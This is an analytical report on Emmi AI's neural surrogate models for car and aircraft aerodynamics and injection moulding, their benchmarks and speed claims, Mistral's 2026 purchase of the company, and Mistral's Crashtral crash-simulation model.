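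*CANTO* (2026), a transformer that works with CAD models, performed about as well as AB-UPT on DrivAer. It predicted velocity better, while AB-UPT was marginally better on surface pressure. Those AB-UPT figures came from Emmi AI, so they reflect its own tuning. CANTO's developers trained AB-UPT themselves on two other datasets. CANTO's surface-pressure error was lower than AB-UPT's on WindsorML, a set of simplified cars, and 19.8% lower on HiLiftAeroML, an aircraft dataset. AB-UPT may be weaker on aircraft of this kind, but the gap could also arise if CANTO's developers tuned AB-UPT less carefully than Emmi AI would have.

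*FSAN* (2026) compared the FSAN model with AB-UPT at matched sizes and training settings, using 1,000 of the roughly 30,000 transonic wing simulations that Emmi AI's researchers had helped to publish. AB-UPT had a surface-pressure error of 7.6%, and FSAN did slightly better. FSAN's developers emphasise that it needs only surface data, while AB-UPT also needs the much larger files for the surrounding air. This is true of the full AB-UPT model, but the CarBench team and *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* both ran it on surfaces alone, so FSAN's advantage in data requirements is smaller than it looks.

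### Weak baselines

In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim argued that research on machine learning for fluid equations relied on weak baselines. Researchers often claimed large speed gains by comparing a network with a slow or unnecessarily precise solver. A fairer test would compare the two at equal accuracy or equal running time.

Emmi AI's SUV and aircraft comparisons don't meet that standard, because they only compare AB-UPT with other neural networks. The DrivAer simulations are also a very slow baseline, at about 61,000 processor hours per car. AB-UPT's pressure predictions differ from them by about 4%, and a simpler simulation might come equally close with much less computation. The DrivAerNet++ simulations took about 370 processor hours each. If engineers would otherwise have used one of those, AB-UPT's speed advantage would be roughly 165 times smaller. It would still be large, because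 370 processor hours is nearly four hours on 100 processors, while AB-UPT needed about half a minute on one graphics processor for a full SUV prediction.

AB-UPT may also have looked better than it was because the neural models it was compared with were weak. In Emmi AI's DrivAer test, AB-UPT had 60% more weights than Transolver, but CarBench suggests that size explains little of its lead there. Tripling Transolver's size in CarBench reduced its error by only 3%, whereas AB-UPT's pressure error in the DrivAer test was 21% lower than Transolver's. CarBench also offers some support for Emmi AI's decision to leave out Transolver++, which did worse than the original Transolver in CarBench too, although it was also the smaller model.

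### Test designs close to the training designs

The CarBench team criticises earlier car benchmarks for using few test cars from a narrow range of shapes, which can make a model appear to generalise well because the test is easy. The team's 95% margins of error are at most 0.25 percentage points with 1,154 test cars. With 50 cars, they would grow by a factor of √(1,154/50) ≈ 4.8, to about 1.2 points, which is more than AB-UPT's one-point lead over the large Transolver. Emmi AI used 50 test cars for its DrivAer results. Those cars vary less, which the team also criticises, so Emmi AI's margins were probably narrower than 1.2 points.

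The criticism applies to most of AB-UPT's published results. The main exceptions are the results for transonic wings outside the training range and the extrapolation test by Kim and colleagues.

Cenzato, Karch and colleagues (2026) write in *Ground-Wing* that current surrogates do not give satisfactory results for complete racing cars, because the flow is complicated and the shape changes a great deal between designs. The researchers, most of whom work at BMW or Nvidia, started with a single component and simulated 194 front wings at four heights above the road, running 770 simulations in all. Close to the ground, air speeds up in the gap under the wing and can choke if the gap is too narrow, so a small change in height can have a large effect. They write that no earlier public dataset treated ground clearance as a design variable in its own right.

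The researchers chose AB-UPT as one of six models for this benchmark, alongside GeoTransolver and DoMINO. To test the models on unfamiliar shapes, they set aside 15 of the 27 wing profiles. Thirteen of those are averages of two other profiles, so most of the test shapes lie between known ones.

### Solver results instead of measurements

All these comparisons, like those in Emmi AI's two main AB-UPT papers, treat a solver's results as the true values. The CarBench team acknowledges that its scores therefore don't account for errors in the simulations. For DrivAerNet++, the solver's results differed from wind tunnel measurements by less than 3% for fastbacks and less than 5% for the other two body styles.

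In *Fluid Intelligence* (November 2025), Brandstetter, Neil Ashton of Nvidia and Siddhartha Mishra of ETH Zurich address the quality and range of training data. They break industrial computational fluid dynamics down into its components and ask what it would take to build a foundation model for it. They propose a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to build it. Their formula includes the resources needed to produce the simulations as well as to train the model, and they use it to estimate how much computing and time such a model would need.

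The researchers conclude that the best route is to train on "high-fidelity transient data", meaning detailed simulations of how a flow changes over time. AB-UPT's main results are based on averaged flows. Training on the successive states of each flow would give a network many more examples from each car. The network would also have to learn how air moves from one moment to the next, which may carry over better to new shapes. But it might also have to predict flows step by step, which would make it much slower than AB-UPT.

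More detailed simulations would address only part of the criticism about measurements, because even the DrivAer simulations, which follow the flow over time, predicted more drag for the baseline car than wind tunnel tests showed.

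## What use by customers shows

Emmi AI's best-documented commercial work is in injection moulding, in which a machine presses molten plastic into a mould to make parts such as bottle caps and car bumpers. The German software company SIMCON helped build Emmi AI's injection moulding model and now offers a version of it to its own customers. Public information about this work is the closest there is to evidence of how engineers use what Emmi AI makes, but almost all of it comes from the two companies.

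### What a mould designer needs to predict

The melt enters the mould through one or more openings called gates, then cools until the part is solid enough to eject. Toolmakers have to cut the mould from steel before anyone can make a part, so mistakes are expensive to fix. According to the University of Augsburg's *Using AI to achieve the ideal injection-moulded component* (2026), engineers use software beforehand to work out where to inject the plastic, how quickly the part will cool and how much it will warp.

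Engineers look first at the filling pattern, which shows how far the plastic has flowed at each moment. The plastic may never reach a far corner, or it may trap a pocket of air. Where two streams meet, they form a weld line, which is often visible and weaker than the plastic around it. Altair's *Get better injection molding parts and mold designs, faster* advertises Cadmould, SIMCON's conventional solver, as a way to find such faults before building the mould.

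SOLIDWORKS's *Comparing Plastics Injection Molding Simulation Results to Real-World Molded Parts* (2024) calls the filling pattern the most fundamental result, because if it is wrong, the predicted pressure will be wrong too. A simplified case shows why. To push a liquid of constant viscosity through a flat channel, a machine needs a pressure of

Δp = 12ηLQ / (wh³)

where η is the viscosity, Q the volume entering per second, and L, w and h the channel's length, width and thickness. Suppose plastic with a viscosity of 100 pascal-seconds enters along one end of a plate 200 mm long, 100 mm wide and 2 mm thick, at 50 cubic centimetres per second. It fills the plate in 0.8 seconds, and the pressure rises to 15 megapascals, about 150 times that of the atmosphere. If the plate were 1 mm thick, the same flow would need eight times as much pressure, or 120 megapascals.

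Real plastics become less viscous as the shear rate rises. The shear rate measures how sharply the plastic's speed changes between the middle of the channel and the wall, where the plastic sticks. In the formula's simplified case, the shear rate at the wall is 6Q/(wh²), or 750 per second for the thicker plate and 3,000 for the thinner one. For a plastic that thins strongly under shear, halving the thickness might only triple the pressure.

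Cooling has the opposite effect and makes the plastic more viscous. Where the plastic touches the steel, it freezes into a layer that narrows the channel. If the front of the flow freezes, the rest of the mould stays empty. A solver therefore has to compute pressure, temperature and shear rate together as the mould fills.

Engineers also need results for the stages after filling. In its webinar *From Colors to Clarity*, SIMCON teaches them to predict surface defects from the thickness of the frozen layer and to shorten the production cycle based on when the gate freezes.

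### NeuralMould

Emmi AI announced its moulding model, NeuralMould, on 10 February 2026. Its product page, *NeuralMould*, describes the model as a variant of AB-UPT. An engineer supplies the mould's shape, the material's properties, the gate positions and the process settings. NeuralMould then predicts pressure, temperature and shear rate throughout the part, and the curves of pressure and flow rate at each gate. It accepts more than ten settings and can handle shapes with over a million mesh points.

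Moulding is harder to predict in one respect than the flows in the main AB-UPT tests on cars, because the region that contains plastic grows over time, while the car tests required only a single averaged flow. Emmi AI hasn't explained how it changed AB-UPT to handle this. It calls the predictions "rollouts", which usually means that a network predicts a series of states over time, as the original UPT did.

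NeuralMould also has what Emmi AI calls "built-in flowrate conservation laws". It gives no equation, but the basic principle is that the plastic entering the mould must equal the plastic that appears inside it. If V is the filled volume and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the flow rates at the gates, then approximately

dV/dt = Q₁ + Q₂ + …

If two gates deliver 30 and 20 cubic centimetres per second, 25 cubic centimetres of the mould should be full after half a second. The equation is approximate because melted plastic compresses slightly under pressure. Such a rule would go further than the published AB-UPT, which could predict air appearing from nowhere. But the total can be right while the plastic is in the wrong place. For example, if the network predicts 5 cubic centimetres too much in one arm of a mould (15 instead of 10) and 5 too little in the other, the total volume is still correct.

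Emmi AI's announcement, *NeuralMould* (2026), puts the training data at over a million simulated fillings across thousands of materials. The product page describes the volume as "almost petabytes", while SIMCON gives it as hundreds of terabytes. These figures are compatible. If each number takes four bytes, storing three quantities at a million points takes about 12 megabytes for each moment. At 40 moments per filling, a million fillings would take about 480 terabytes, or roughly half a petabyte.

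Most manufacturers couldn't produce such a collection. Even at half an hour each, a million solver runs would take 57 years on one machine. Emmi AI doesn't say who ran them, but SIMCON probably contributed a great deal. SIMCON's chief executive, Bastiaan Oud, said in European Business' *How Plastic Injection Molding Becomes Smarter* that the company could draw on data from more than 30 years in the market and had been training AI models for several years. A customer who uses the finished network doesn't have to pay for such simulations, which were the main cost in the break-even calculation for cars.

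Neither company says how many different shapes the million fillings cover, which matters for Emmi AI's promise of "Any geometry. Any material. Any injection gates." They could be 100,000 shapes with ten settings each or 1,000 shapes with 1,000 settings each. A network trained on the second collection would have far fewer shapes from which to learn how an unfamiliar one fills. Emmi AI also lists more than 1,000 "tested real company products", but it doesn't say whether the network was trained on them or how it performed.

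### The Cadmould AI Solver

SIMCON launched the commercial version of the model, the Cadmould AI Solver, in March 2026. In its announcement, SIMCON says it developed the product with Emmi AI and that engineers get the filling pattern, pressure and temperature within seconds, including for new kinds of parts, without retraining the network. SIMCON also opened a free research preview that runs in a web browser.

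The arrangement gave Emmi AI a way to reach manufacturers without its own sales force. SIMCON reports thousands of customers in industries such as cars, aerospace, consumer electronics and medical devices, but it hasn't published how many of them use the AI Solver.

Both companies call the model the world's first Large Engineering Model for injection moulding. "Large Engineering Model" is Emmi AI's own term, so readers can learn little about rivals from this claim. A University of Augsburg team led by Nils Meyer has combined conventional physics models with neural ones in software that also gives answers within seconds.

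SIMCON advises engineers to explore many designs with the AI Solver, choose one, and still check that design in its conventional solver, Cadmould Flex, before manufacturing. It calls this final check the "highest-precision validation". SIMCON sells both products, so it has a commercial reason to recommend both. But it is also the company best placed to compare them, and by giving this advice it acknowledges that the AI Solver is less accurate.

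At launch, the AI Solver could not predict shrinkage or warpage, which SIMCON listed as a future capability. Siemens' *CADMOULD and VARIMOS by SIMCON* and Altair's page both describe conventional Cadmould as covering the process from filling to warpage. A designer of a flat phone cover could use the AI Solver to place the gate so that the mould fills evenly, but would need Cadmould Flex to learn whether the cover would stay flat as it cooled.

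### Conflicting speed claims

Emmi AI gives two different speeds for NeuralMould on the same page. It says that a conventional simulation takes 30 to 60 minutes and NeuralMould takes one or two seconds, which makes the network 900 to 3,600 times faster. It also advertises a speed-up of 200 times, which would mean that predictions take 9 to 18 seconds.

SIMCON puts the speedup at up to 1,000 times. Emmi AI was advertising "1000x" for its models in general on its home page in November 2025, three months before it announced NeuralMould. The Augsburg team claims up to 100 times for its own tool.

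The two NeuralMould figures could both be correct if they measure different things. The figure of one or two seconds might cover only the network's calculation, while the factor of 200 might also include loading the part and preparing the results. The companies may also have used different solver settings or parts. Neither has published the hardware or mesh sizes behind its figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the speed-up comes from the method and how much from running the network on a faster processor.

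The disagreement hardly matters to an engineer waiting at a desk, who saves more than 29 minutes of a 30-minute wait whether the network takes two seconds or 18. It matters more when a program searches automatically through 10,000 combinations of gates and settings, which would take under six hours at two seconds each and 50 hours at 18. A solver that needs an hour per run would take more than a year on one machine.

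SIMCON also advertises that users can explore thousands of variations in a day. This claim is consistent with all of Emmi AI's figures, because even the slowest speed they imply would allow 4,800 predictions in 24 hours.

### A 5% error

Emmi AI reports "Consistent 5% relative errors", measured against a conventional solver, which its page labels the "ground truth". SIMCON describes the AI Solver as accurate but gives no error rate.

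Emmi AI doesn't say which quantity the figure refers to or how it calculated the average. If the quantity is temperature, the size of the error depends on the scale. For plastic that enters at 230 °C, or 503 kelvin, a 5% error is about 12 degrees if calculated from the Celsius temperature and 25 degrees if calculated from the kelvin temperature. The larger error could change the prediction of whether a thin section freezes before it fills.

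An average also doesn't show whether the network is accurate enough for a particular design decision. Suppose two streams of plastic start 200 mm apart and flow towards each other at the same speed. They meet in the middle and form a weld line. If the network predicts a speed 5% too high for one stream and 5% too low for the other, it places the line 5 mm from its true position. That error would be harmless on a hidden, lightly loaded surface, but if the true line ran through a screw hole, the designer might not notice that the part would be weak there.

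An error of this size may be acceptable for early comparisons. An engineer choosing between a gate that needs 60 megapascals and one that needs 100 would make the same choice despite a 5% error in either figure. The engineer would need the conventional solver to choose between designs that differ by only 2%, as with closely matched aircraft wings. SIMCON's advice to narrow down the options with the AI Solver and verify the final choice with Cadmould Flex suits both cases.

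Emmi AI's general advertising is less careful. NeuralMould is an approximation, and Emmi AI has published its error, but the company writes on its company page, "Others approximate. We solve the actual physics."

### Reports from users

The only testimonial on the product page is from Oud, who praises Emmi AI's technical credibility and speed and says SIMCON "loved collaborating" to bring NeuralMould into engineering work. The testimonial appears under a heading about the trust of leading manufacturing companies, but SIMCON makes software, not plastic parts. SIMCON also sells the resulting product, so Oud has a financial interest in its success.

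His endorsement carries some weight because SIMCON has its own solver and 30 years of experience in moulding, so it could test the model thoroughly before releasing it under the Cadmould name. A poor product would also damage its reputation with existing customers. The partnership is therefore reasonable evidence that specialists found the model good enough to release for early design work. It doesn't replace a published test, because SIMCON hasn't disclosed what accuracy it required.

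Richter Werkzeugbau, a toolmaker and so closer to production, supplied the part that Emmi AI uses on its product page to compare NeuralMould's filling pattern with the solver's. Emmi AI thanks the firm for the geometry but doesn't say whether Richter used NeuralMould to design a mould or what it thought of the prediction.

Trade magazine coverage adds no test results. ETMM's *New Cadmould AI Solver accelerates early injection moulding development* reprints most of SIMCON's announcement and labels it as a press release. D2P Magazine repeats the claims but cautiously writes that the product "is said to" give instant feedback. *Cadmould AI Solver speeds simulations* (Hanna, 2026), a short product notice, repeats the figure of one-thousandth of the usual time. All three articles rely on information from SIMCON, so they are not independent support for the speed claim.

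Software review sites don't provide the missing evidence either. G2's *Cadmould Flex Reviews* shows an average of 5.0 out of 5, but from only four reviews, all of the conventional product.

Better evidence could come from SIMCON's Partner Program. Industrial companies that join it work with SIMCON's engineers to test the AI Solver against their own parts, and they get early access to new features. None of them appears to have published its results. Even if some do, the partners will probably be companies that were already interested in the technology, and those with disappointing results may have less reason to publish them.

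### What a user would have to measure

A manufacturer could start by running both solvers on parts it has already designed, ideally ones that neither SIMCON nor Emmi AI has had access to. It would learn more from recording wrong decisions than from averaging errors over every point. For example, the AI Solver might miss an unfilled corner, or predict that a machine can fill a mould when the required pressure is above the machine's limit.

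Such a test needs a fair number of parts. If the AI Solver leads to a wrong decision on 9.5% of all parts, the chance of finding no wrong decisions in 30 randomly chosen parts is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. A manufacturer that found none in 30 parts could therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate was below about one in ten. To be as confident that the rate was below one in a hundred, it would need about 300 parts without a wrong decision.

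The engineering time saved would be much smaller than the speed-up of the simulation. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a part, spending 20 minutes on each to set it up and study the result, while the solver takes 45 minutes per version. The job takes 1,300 minutes if the engineer waits for every run. With an AI Solver that answers in two seconds, followed by one final run of the conventional solver, it takes about 446 minutes. That makes the job only 2.9 times faster, although the simulation of each version is 1,350 times faster. If the engineer would have done other work during the solver runs, the saving in paid hours is smaller still, though the design is finished sooner. The engineer might also use the speed to try 200 versions, and the benefit would then be a better part rather than a shorter project.

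Finally, the manufacturer would have to compare the predictions with moulded plastic. A common method is the short shot, in which the operator stops the injection early and sees how far the plastic has flowed. In the SOLIDWORKS validation, a team from CYCU, a university in Taiwan, compared the conventional solver's filling predictions with real mouldings of three test shapes. SOLIDWORKS published the results to promote its software, but they do come from physical parts. Neither Emmi AI nor SIMCON has published such a comparison for the neural model.

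Without one, the 5% is of little use for judging accuracy on the real process, because it leaves out the solver's error. A manufacturer with pressure sensors in its moulds could measure both errors for its own parts.

### Power grids, crash tests and a second model

Emmi AI's founders have also named power grid stabilisation and vehicle crash testing as uses for their technology, but these are much less well documented than its use in injection moulding.

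The closest link to power grids is on the company page, where Emmi AI says its foundation models range "from power transformers to injection molding". A power transformer is the equipment that changes the voltage on a grid, not the type of neural network. The heat produced in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so 10% more current produces 21% more heat. A neural surrogate that quickly predicted the hottest point could help engineers design better cooling, or help an operator judge how long a transformer could safely carry extra load.

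Stabilising a grid is a different problem from modelling the temperature of one transformer, because operators have to keep voltage and frequency within narrow limits across the whole network while supply and demand change. A transformer model could only help them make some of the decisions this requires. Emmi AI doesn't appear to have published a named product, a customer or a test result for either task.

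The venture firm 3VC, one of Emmi AI's lead investors, mentions a second proprietary model, but it isn't clear which one. NeuralDEM is unlikely because it is public. The product NeuralCFD is more plausible, since a company can publish a design such as AB-UPT and still keep the weights it trains for customers private. It could also be the power transformer model or one Emmi AI never announced. The remark is therefore not evidence that another product is in use.

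The large customers that Emmi AI mentions without naming are just as hard to assess. They may well exist, as manufacturers often keep such projects confidential. But without a name, a task or a result, readers cannot tell whether these customers used Emmi AI's models in routine design work or only paid for a trial.

BMW Group (2026) announced in July, after Emmi AI's sale, that it was working with Mistral on AI for crash simulations. Emmi AI has no crash-test customer or product on record from its time as an independent company.

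## The sale to Mistral and what followed

Mistral announced on 19 May 2026 that it was buying Emmi AI, about seventeen and a half months after Emmi AI's founding declaration. According to the press release that LIAA published that day, the companies had entered into a definitive agreement, a binding contract that sets the price and conditions of a sale. The buyer becomes the owner only at closing, once both sides have met the conditions.

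### From agreement to closing

Early news coverage did not make that distinction. French Tech Journal and The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) both reported that Mistral had already acquired the company. But in a statement dated 23 May, Mistral still described the staff's move as yet to happen, and DORDA, Emmi AI's law firm, wrote that the team would join "upon closing".

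The date the sale closed doesn't appear to be public. It was probably before 2 July, when Swisspreneur described the acquisition in the past tense and introduced Dennis Just as a Mistral vice-president. Mistral had planned for the staff to join in May, at most twelve days after the announcement. That is fast but possible for a company of about 30 people, and some employees may have started work at Mistral before it formally owned Emmi AI.

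Less is known about the talks. Johannes Brandstetter has said the decision came within ten days. Just told Swisspreneur that Emmi AI chose Mistral over other offers, but the other bidders and their prices are not public. The two accounts are compatible, since the founders could have known several possible buyers for months and decided quickly once they had firm offers.

Emmi AI could probably have refused every offer, because it had raised €15 million only 13 months earlier. This freedom would have strengthened its position in price negotiations, as would a serious rival bid. But the evidence for rival bids is weak, because it comes from a founder speaking after the sale, and founders generally prefer to present a sale as a choice among several good options.

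### What Mistral wanted

In its statement, Mistral gave commercial and scientific reasons for the purchase. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the deal would make the company "the partner of choice for manufacturers" in fields such as aerospace, cars and semiconductors. Mistral also planned to build AI agents for engineers. These are language models that carry out tasks by operating engineering software.

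A language model can write the script that starts a solver, but it still has to wait for the result. Suppose an agent tries 100 mirror shapes to reduce a car's drag. At 40 hours for each DrivAer simulation, running them one after another would take 4,000 hours, or five and a half months. AB-UPT needed 2.1 seconds to predict the surface values for an SUV, so 100 predictions would take three and a half minutes. The agent could then run the solver on only the best few shapes.

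The final solver runs would be essential because a search tends to favour designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates. If all 100 mirrors had the same drag and the surrogate's errors were random with a standard deviation of 2 drag counts, the lowest prediction would on average be about 5 counts too low. The agent would then report an improvement that doesn't exist. With 10,000 mirrors, the false improvement would grow to nearly 8 counts. Neither company appears to have published a test of an agent that uses Emmi AI's models in this way.

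Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, said the purchase would also lead to real-time simulations and digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that engineers update with measurements from it. A fast surrogate is useful here because a solver that takes hours can't keep pace with a running machine.

Mistral's scientific plans included using "unique industrial data" of the kind large manufacturers hold in their archives of old simulations. Mistral already had large industrial customers, so it could offer Emmi AI's researchers a better chance of working with such data than they had as a small company in Linz. This may be one reason the founders preferred Mistral, although the public summary of Just's interview doesn't give his reasons.

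Manufacturers are reluctant to send unreleased designs to an outside AI provider, so Mistral lets customers download models and run them on their own servers. Emmi AI's models were small, which suited this approach. A carmaker could run AB-UPT, and even retrain it, on a single graphics processor in its own building.

### Whether Mistral was buying staff or technology

Brandstetter has described the deal as an acqui-hire, a purchase made mainly for the staff. Mistral's plans for the team fit that description. It assigned all of Emmi AI's researchers and engineers, more than 30 people, to its existing Science and Applied AI teams, and in its statement it didn't describe Emmi AI as a separate business with its own products and sales targets.

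Mistral also didn't need to buy Emmi AI to get the design of AB-UPT, which Emmi AI had already published. It did need people who could make the design work well. In CarBench, AB-UPT was less accurate when outsiders trained it than with Emmi AI's own weights, perhaps partly because training it well takes practical knowledge that the paper doesn't contain.

The purchase did bring Mistral some technology. Emmi AI had unpublished trained weights and software, as well as NeuralMould and the partnership with SIMCON. Mistral wrote that Emmi AI's models would complement its own. It hasn't said how much of the price was for staff and how much for technology. The two are hard to separate because models like these lose much of their value if the people who know how to adapt them leave.

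### The price

Neither company has published the price, and The Next Web reported that Mistral did not disclose the terms. French Tech Journal's sources put the price close to €300 million in cash and shares. Sifted, a European startup news site, citing internal documents, reported a valuation of up to €330 million, also in cash and shares.

The Sifted figure is the better evidence, because a document written for a transaction is usually more precise than a source's recollection, but internal documents may describe a proposal that later changed. "Up to" suggests that the full amount depends on conditions, such as the founders staying for a certain time or the team reaching agreed targets. For example, a fixed price of €300 million plus a conditional €30 million would fit both reports. The reports may also share a source, so their similarity only modestly supports either figure.

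Mistral paid €300 million to €330 million for Emmi AI, about 20 to 22 times what the startup had raised in its seed round. Emmi AI had 30 to 35 employees, so the price works out to between €8.6 million and €11 million per person. It was also more than 12 times French Tech Journal's €24.3 million estimate of the value of Koyeb, a Paris cloud company that Mistral had bought in February.

A high price is weak evidence that Emmi AI's models are accurate. Mistral had the expertise to examine the technology and presumably did so before buying it. But a buyer can also pay to get scarce researchers, enter a new market earlier or prevent a rival from hiring the team. Other offers, if there really were any, could also have raised the price.

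Each 10% stake in Emmi AI would have brought its seller up to €33 million. NXAI's stake is not public, but if it was 10%, Sepp Hochreiter would have indirectly held 2.6%, worth up to about €8.6 million.

### How the value of the shares changed

Because Mistral paid partly in shares, the value of the deal has changed since May. Mistral is privately owned and has no daily share price, so the best guide is the valuation at which it raises money. *Mistral AI's Bold Move* (2026), a blog post by Code Mastery Centre, puts the valuation at €11.7 billion after a funding round in September 2025. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of around €21 billion, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

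If C is the cash, S the original value of the shares, and P₀ and P₁ the old and new share prices, the package is now worth

V = C + S × P₁/P₀

The split between cash and shares is not public, nor is the price at which Mistral issued the shares. If Mistral paid the full €330 million, with 70% of it in shares priced at its September 2025 valuation, the sellers would have received €99 million in cash and €231 million in shares.

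The change in the share price depends on whether the €21 billion includes the €3 billion of new money, which Landauro and Howcroft don't specify. New money adds to a company's valuation without making the existing shares more valuable. If the €21 billion includes it, the existing shares were worth €18 billion, and the package was worth

99 + 231 × 18/11.7 ≈ €454 million

If the new money comes on top of the €21 billion, the package was worth

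99 + 231 × 21/11.7 ≈ €514 million

Both figures are slightly too high because they ignore any shares that Mistral issued between the two rounds. The shares for Emmi AI alone would have added about 2% to the total, which lowers the figures by €7 million to €8 million.

The issue price matters much more. By May 2026 the September 2025 valuation was eight months old, and Mistral may have argued that its shares were already worth more. In the months before the new round, Leprince-Ringuet of Sifted was already writing about a possible fundraising at close to the eventual valuation. With the same split, the package would have changed as follows:

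| Valuation at which Mistral issued the shares | September value if €21 billion includes the new money | September value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| €11.7 billion | €454 million | €514 million |
| €15 billion | €376 million | €422 million |
| €20 billion | €307 million | €342 million |

In one of these cases, the sellers would have lost money on paper by September. The split has a smaller effect. If only half of the €330 million was in shares at the old price, the package would have been worth €419 million or €461 million. French companies must register capital increases, so a filing could eventually show how many shares Mistral issued and at what price.

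The package would be worth €1 billion only if the shares rose to €901 million, 3.9 times their assumed original value. Mistral's existing shares would then be worth about €46 billion in total, more than twice the September valuation.

The increase since May is also only on paper, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the timing of any stock market listing was "still up in the air". Investors in a funding round often receive shares with special rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold for less than they expected. If Emmi AI's owners received ordinary shares, those shares would be worth less than the price set in the round. Some owners may also lose part of their shares if they leave early, a common condition when a buyer mainly wants the staff.

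Mistral's valuation rose faster than its sales forecast. Around the time of the deal, the company expected revenue of more than €1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Code Mastery Centre. In September, Bergqvist forecast $1 billion, or about €860 million, in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. Annual recurring revenue is what existing contracts would bring in over a full year, so a growing company can reach $1 billion in December after earning much less over the year. The two forecasts may have loosely described the same target, but the later one was no higher.

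There is little reason to credit Emmi AI with the rise in Mistral's valuation. Bergqvist said the new money would fund Mistral's models and frontier research. He also stressed that Europe needed its own AI provider, a concern that had grown in June when the United States limited foreign access to two Anthropic models.

### The founders, the staff and the Linz office

According to Swisspreneur, Just became Mistral's vice-president for manufacturing solutions. The post suits his background in running companies and selling products, and suggests that Mistral wanted him to work with industrial customers. By December 2026, Brandstetter was vice-president of AI for engineering (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*). Miks Mikelsons' role after the sale doesn't appear to be public.

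Mistral has also hired for this work from outside Emmi AI. Neil Ashton, now its vice-president of computational engineering, led the DrivAer simulations, which produced the best-known public data on which Emmi AI tested AB-UPT. He was at Nvidia when he wrote *Fluid Intelligence* with Brandstetter, who helped develop AB-UPT and now also works at Mistral.

Emmi AI's name was still in use at least two months after the agreement. On 22 July, Austria's economy minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, and the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, visited "the Linz deep-tech company Emmi AI", according to the ministry's press release, APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026). The release described Brandstetter as Emmi AI's co-founder and chief scientist and mentioned Mistral only as a company relying on Austrian research. The sale may already have closed by then, since a company can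 keep its name and legal form under a new owner. By December, Mistral was presenting its physics work under its own name.

The ministry put the number of employees at more than 30, from eleven nations. Emmi AI had used the same figures before the sale, so they may come from an old fact sheet and are not good evidence that everyone stayed. Mistral hasn't published how many of the original team still work there, which is one of the better measures of whether an acqui-hire succeeded.

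Linz became an official Mistral location alongside Munich and other cities, according to DORDA. INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *Mistral AI* also reported on the new site in late June. An official location makes it more likely that the researchers can stay in Austria, where Brandstetter had his professorship. But Emmi AI's staff had worked from eight places, so the site doesn't show how many jobs are in Linz.

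Hattmannsdorfer presented the purchase as proof of the quality of Austrian research and education. He also said that Austria wanted future technologies to be developed in the country and sold to the world from there. The sale meets only part of that aim, because development can continue in Linz but a Paris company now decides what to develop and sell. Brandstetter said in the same press release that it was crucial for companies like Emmi AI to find enough funding as they grow, but he did not say that a lack of funding had led to the sale.

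BMW became the first prominent carmaker to work publicly with Mistral on crash simulation. Awan (2026) reported the partnership on 29 May, ten days after the Emmi AI announcement. According to Auffray's *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests*, the two companies are training a model on a petabyte of BMW's simulation data to analyse crash tests. A project of that size takes time to arrange, so BMW and Mistral probably began discussions before the sale. Nvidia provided the infrastructure on which Mistral trained its own crash model, according to Schock's *Mistral Crashtral* (2026).

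### Crashtral

Mistral announced its crash model, Mistral Crash Dynamics or "Crashtral", on 3 December 2026. It is the company's first physics foundation model and the first public result of its physics work since the purchase. Brandstetter and Ashton presented it to the press together, so it isn't solely the Linz team's product. Emmi AI had published almost nothing on crash dynamics, which supports the view that Mistral was buying expertise more than finished products.

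Crashtral predicts how a whole vehicle deforms when it hits a wall head-on. Mistral trained it on about 40,000 simulations of eight vehicles and made versions with 29 million, 358 million and 1.5 billion weights. *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the full collection has 55,049 simulations of ten vehicles and took about 12 million processor hours, or about 218 hours per crash. At around three cents an hour, the cloud price used in the DrivAer estimate, the collection would have cost about $400,000, which Emmi AI could have afforded from its seed round.

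#### Patches instead of anchors

Like AB-UPT, Crashtral is a transformer that skips the solver's time steps. A user chooses a moment in the crash, and the network predicts the vehicle's state at that moment in one pass. Crashtral divides every part of the vehicle into patches of up to 128 neighbouring elements and represents each patch as one token, whereas AB-UPT chooses anchors. About a million elements become about 10,000 tokens, which cuts the number of comparisons from a trillion to 100 million.

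The patches follow the surface of each part because straight-line distance can be a misleading guide to which points move together in a crash. Two metal panels a few millimetres apart may move in different directions, while two points at opposite ends of a beam move together. Crashtral also has tokens for welds, bolts and other connections, through which one part pulls on another. It first predicts how each part moves as a rigid object, then corrects the movement of each patch, and finally of each point.

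#### Errors against rival models

On one pickup truck, the three sizes of Crashtral's design had average position errors of 7.80, 7.33 and 7.11 millimetres, from smallest to largest, according to Razzaq. The best rival, SMART, had errors of 9.22, 8.81 and 8.48 at the same sizes. The smallest Crashtral had a lower error than the largest SMART, so its lead comes from the design and not just the number of weights. Making Crashtral about 50 times larger reduced its error by only 9%.

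Engineers also need to know how hard the crash would be on the people inside. Schock reports Mistral's results for 873 pickup crashes:

| Quantity | Crashtral error | SMART error |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant load criterion, an estimate of the load on a belted occupant | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration | 5.65% | 7.37% |
| Change in speed | 0.36% | 0.45% |

Peak deceleration is the hardest of the three to predict because it depends on a few milliseconds of the crash, while the other two depend on a longer period, so errors can cancel out. All these figures come from Mistral, and outside researchers haven't yet tested the model. Schock doesn't name AB-UPT among the rivals, so the results don't show how much the new design improves on Emmi AI's.

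#### New vehicles

Emmi AI's experiments gave mixed evidence on whether training on several designs helps a network with another one, but Crashtral's results are more encouraging. Faisal (2026) reports in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* that one model trained on all eight vehicles did better than eight models trained on one vehicle each. The eight-vehicle model needed 44 new simulations to reach a target accuracy on an unfamiliar truck, while a single-vehicle model needed 108. Mistral also reports that adapting the model to a finer mesh than any in its original training data took 18 times less data than training a model from scratch.

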